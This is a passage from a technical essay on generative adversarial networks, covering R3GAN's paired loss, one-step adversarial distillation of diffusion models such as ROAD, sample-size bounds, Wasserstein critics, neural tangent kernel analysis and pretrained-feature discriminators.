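Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried to build a strong GAN without the tricks that earlier designs had accumulated. Their model, R3GAN, uses a paired objective from earlier work by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t}) .$$

In the paired objective, the discriminator tries to score each generated image above a real one, and the generator tries to reverse the order. The 2014 objective instead averages the loss over real and generated images separately. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower that loss by moving every output just across the boundary, even if they all land in the same place. Comparing each output with individual real images prevents this. Huang and colleagues cite a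 proof by Sun and colleagues that the 2014 objective has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and the paired objective has none.

Pairing does not stop training from going in circles. In the Dirac-GAN, the paired objective differs from the original only by a constant, so the parameters follow the same circle. Huang and colleagues therefore add the R1 and R2 gradient penalties. They prove that training with either penalty converges at a linear rate if it starts near the equilibrium, under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues' theorem.

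They tested the loss on Stacked MNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits in 1,000 equally likely ways. With R1 alone, training soon diverged under both objectives. With both penalties, training with the 2014 objective produced 693 of the combinations, and training with the paired objective produced all 1,000. The divergence is consistent with the theorem, because training starts far from the equilibrium, where R1 does little to control the discriminator's slope at generated images.

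The table gives the full model's FID scores, where lower is better, and its recall. The diffusion column shows the best diffusion model in the paper's comparison.

| Dataset | R3GAN, 1 step | Diffusion (steps) | StyleGAN-XL, 1 step | R3GAN's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 (35) | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.39 (79) | not given | 0.53 |
| Faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 4.98 (200) | 2.19 | 0.49 |
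| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 1.27 | 2.87 (1,000) | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 (79) | 1.52 | 0.59 |

Many diffusion models reach a recall of about 0.63 on 64-pixel ImageNet, so R3GAN's samples are slightly less varied than theirs. These scores do not rule out memorisation, because a model can improve its FID by copying training images. Huang and colleagues did not test the model on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

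### Adversarial losses for diffusion models

Distillation trains a fast "student" generator from a slow diffusion model, the "teacher". *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) gave the student the architecture and weights of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, and trained it to produce an image in one step, using a single adversarial loss and 500,000 images. On 10,000 test captions, the student had an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for SDXL itself. With a second teacher, SD3.5-M, the one-step student had an FID of 13.73, against 18.01 for the teacher using 40 steps.

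The student can beat its teacher because it trains directly on real photographs and uses the teacher only for its initial weights. Li and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best FID, which biases the reported FID downward. On SD3.5-M, the student scored worse than several competing four-step models on automatic predictions of human preference.

*Adversarial Flow Models* starts from random weights instead. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, its one-step generator reached an FID of 2.38, and a version with 112 layers reached 1.94. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a lower one-step FID of 1.29 without adversarial training.

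The approach has also spread to video and audio. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes how adversarial post-training produced one-step text-to-video generators and then models that stream video one frame at a time. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a paired discriminator, like R3GAN's, to turn a pretrained audio model into a one-step generator.

### Do real sample sizes meet the bounds?

The covering argument extends to R3GAN's paired loss. For a fixed discriminator with scores in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, swapping one of the $m$ real images moves the average by at most $2\Delta/m$, because the slope of $f$ never exceeds 1, so the average concentrates as fast as before. The table scales up the earlier example, in which a discriminator with a million parameters needed 7 billion samples for an error of 0.1.

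| Model and data | Training images | Trainable discriminator weights | Samples the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3GAN, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 21 million | 150 billion |
| R3GAN, faces at 256 pixels | 70,000 | 23 million | 160 billion |
| R3GAN, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 1.28 million | 107 million | 750 billion |
| ROAD, SDXL | 500,000 | 54 million | 380 billion |

The datasets are too small by factors of about 600,000 to 3 million. The count for ROAD excludes a frozen image encoder, which is valid if the encoder was not trained on the same images.

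The bound is only a sufficient condition, but discriminators do overfit small samples in practice. Huang and colleagues distort R3GAN's training images with increasing probability, up to 0.55 on CIFAR-10, because the discriminator eventually starts to overfit. They also found that extra weights in the low-resolution layers mostly sped up overfitting, while extra weights in the high-resolution layers always improved FID. A bound based on the number of parameters does not distinguish between these weights.

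### Do critics estimate Wasserstein distance?

Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used linear programming to compute the exact Wasserstein distance between the sets, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, whereas a critic in GAN training typically gets at most ten before the generator changes. They divided its estimate by the steepest slope they could find, and the result was about ten times too small. The critic's true steepest slope is at least that steep, so the correctly scaled estimate could be even smaller.

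Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the exact distance and the critic's estimate, because both are based on the same images. Either the network could not represent the best critic or training did not find it. The same problem appeared on eight Gaussian clusters in the plane, where the true distance at the end of GAN training was 6.9 times the critic's estimate.

More accurate distance estimates did not produce better images. A method that closely tracked the distance between batches had already given blurry faces, so Stanczuk and colleagues replaced Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of it. With strong smoothing, 500 samples were enough to bring the measured distance between two batches from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian close to zero. They also computed the divergence exactly for each batch, which removed the critic and its errors. The faces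 were still blurry and lacked variety, so neither a small sample nor a poor critic was the main cause. They attribute these faults to comparing images pixel by pixel.

Limiting the discriminator's steepness improved both the Wasserstein GAN and the 2014 GAN on a small task, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence, on which the 2014 GAN is based, involves no such limit. So the evidence counts against Wasserstein distance as the reason these GANs work, but not against bounds on the neural net distance, which require only the best critic within its class.

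### Is the discriminator near its best?

Guarantees about the neural net distance are useful when that distance is small, meaning that even the best discriminator in the class can barely separate real images from generated ones. The distance does not seem to get that small for successful models. Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators that separated good DCGAN images from real ones almost perfectly, and ROAD gives newer evidence of the same kind.

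ROAD's critic takes as input the encoder's features after fixed random filters have mixed them. In six checkpoints of one run, the average score of real images exceeded that of generated ones by about 5. If the two averages are equally far from zero on opposite sides, an image with an average score gets about 92% probability of the correct label. The critic could therefore still distinguish generated images from real ones, although the generated images were already good.

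When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random one, the gap fell to about 0. This alone might only mean that a critic cannot use features in an unfamiliar arrangement, so they trained new linear classifiers to separate real from generated images under each mixing. From 2,500 steps on, the classifiers did worse under the mixing used in the generator's training than under a new one. The generator had therefore made its remaining errors harder to detect under the mixing it trained against, as a generator can when its discriminator class is too weak.

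Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Two standard augmentation methods for reducing discriminator overfitting lowered it only to 14.46 and 14.38. This suggests that the discriminator's limited view, and not only the sample size, was worsening the generator's output.

### Are images a worst case?

Some pessimistic results, such as the one for shattered sets, depend on target distributions so unstructured that a sample gives no information about unseen points. If photographs were like that, a generator trained on 50,000 of them could not produce convincing new ones. GANs trained on large datasets do produce convincing new images, so images must have structure that networks can exploit.

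The size of this advantage is unknown. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that two samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian would need more than $10^{40}$ points for the distance between them to fall to 0.01. R3GAN's low FID does not show that samples of real images converge faster, because FID compares only the means and covariances of image features.

### Architecture

Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, argue that theories of GANs go wrong by assuming that the discriminator can be any function. Under that assumption, a finite sample determines the discriminator's values only at the sample points, but the generator learns from the discriminator's slope, which depends on the values nearby. In practice, the architecture and training procedure determine those values.

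They study a discriminator whose hidden layers are infinitely wide. Its neural tangent kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how much a training step that raises the score at $x$ also raises the score at $y$, and in this limit the kernel stays constant during training. For $\phi(t) = t$ and a discriminator that starts at zero, the scores after training time $t$ are

$$f_t(\cdot) = t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat Q}[k(x,\cdot)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat P}[k(y,\cdot)]\big) .$$

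Because the generator tries to lower the discriminator's scores for its samples, it then minimises the squared MMD for this kernel. For the data and generator of the Dirac-GAN and the kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the discriminator's slope at $\theta$ is $t\,\theta e^{-\theta^2/2}$, which moves the generator towards 0. The generator can therefore learn even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which supposedly guides it, is log 2 for every nonzero $\theta$. With this kernel the slope is nearly zero when $\theta$ is far from 0, and in the experiments of Franceschi and colleagues the kernels of ReLU networks with bias terms worked better.

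This explanation covers how closely the generator matches the distribution, but only as measured by the kernel. It applies at realistic sample sizes, since 50,000 images are enough for the earlier MMD bound of 0.045 if $k(x,x) \le 1$. But a generator that only copies those images has an expected MMD below 0.005, so the bound cannot explain why GANs produce new images. A fuller bound would need to specify which differences between image distributions the architecture's kernel detects. It could replace the number of parameters with the training time $t$, because the discriminator's norm in the kernel's space is $t$ times the MMD.

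The theory omits much of real training. Franceschi and colleagues restart the discriminator at zero for each generator step. Their main experiments match eight Gaussian clusters with movable points in place of a generator network. Discriminators of ordinary width behaved similarly in these experiments, but that does not show that the kernel stays constant in a large image model.

R3GAN gives more direct evidence that architecture matters. On 256-pixel faces, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, which raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. Their new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modernising the generator and discriminator lowered it to 7.05. The discriminator had 23 to 24 million weights throughout, so a bound based on the weight count would barely have changed.

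### Pretrained features

Many recent discriminators work on pretrained features rather than raw pixels. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), the distillation method LADD uses features from a pretrained diffusion network. *NitroFusion2* (2026) likewise freezes a pretrained diffusion model and trains only small heads on top of it. Such features can capture similarities between images that pixel distances miss, so they are a plausible source of realism in the generated images.

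If a frozen encoder $e$ processes the samples first, the discriminator computes $D(e(x))$ and can compare only the distributions of features. For example, if $e(x) = x^2$, a fair coin with values ±1 and a generator that always outputs +1 both produce the feature 1, so no discriminator can separate them. A bound would therefore need to control both the distance between the feature distributions and what the encoder discards. Only the first is a covering-number problem, and it does not depend on the encoder's size.

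Better features do not always give better generators. In ROAD, the medium-sized version of the encoder DINOv3 gave an FID of 12.08 (lower is better), compared with 15.14 for a smaller version and 16.33 for a larger one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the generator and discriminator.

FID can also overstate the benefit. It uses a network trained on ImageNet, so a discriminator with ImageNet features can improve the score without making the images look better to people, as Huang and colleagues note, citing earlier work. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL, whose discriminator has such features, had a better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). The features may therefore have helped realism more than variety.

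### Starting from a diffusion model

Local convergence theorems assume that training begins near the equilibrium, and a pretrained generator can provide such a start. *AAD-1* (2026), a method for one-step video generation, first trains the generator to match a teacher model's distribution and then adds the adversarial loss, which avoids the instability of a cold start.

If the generator $G_0$ at the start of the adversarial stage has distribution $Q_0$, feeding the same noise to both generators gives

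$$W(P,Q) \ \le\ W(P,Q_0) + \mathbb{E}_z\,|G(z) - G_0(z)| .$$

This explanation concerns fidelity, because the generator can inherit variety that a diffusion model learned from far more data. A bound would have to include the starting error and how far adversarial training moves the outputs, but would not need the discriminator's complexity. It would explain little about ROAD, which starts from the weights of a network meant to take many steps, so its first one-step images are probably poor.

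Pretraining also fixes which image each noise vector should produce, which the adversarial loss leaves open. If the noise and the data are both uniform on $[-1,1]$, the generators $G(z) = z$ and $G(z) = -z$ both match the data distribution exactly. *Adversarial Flow Models* adds a penalty on the average of $|G(z)-z|^2$, which is 0 for the first generator and 4/3 for the second. In the paper's tests with a standard transformer, training without the penalty diverged, leaving an FID above 170. The penalty helps optimisation, and no bound on the distance between distributions could predict this, since both generators produce the same distribution.

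### The human viewer

Arora and colleagues compared human vision to a network of moderate capacity, and this comparison can be stated in terms of the F-variation norm. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a viewer judges the image $x$ to be real. If $h$ is a weighted sum of discriminators in $F$, its averages on real and generated images differ by at most $\|h\|_{F,1}\, d_F(P,Q)$. Bounding how realistic generated images look to people would therefore require measuring that norm, which is the smallest total weight needed to build $h$ from discriminators, and nobody has done so for photographs.

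The generator could also produce images that look realistic to people but that its critic can still detect, since a bound on realism needs to control only the gap for $h$. Stanczuk and colleagues cite work showing that an unconstrained discriminator can tell generated images from real ones by using errors that people cannot see. This would explain how ROAD's images can look good while its critic still separates them from photographs.

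The argument covers only realism, because a function of one image cannot detect the kind of repetition that the birthday test found. A bound on fidelity would have to cover viewers who judge whole batches of images.
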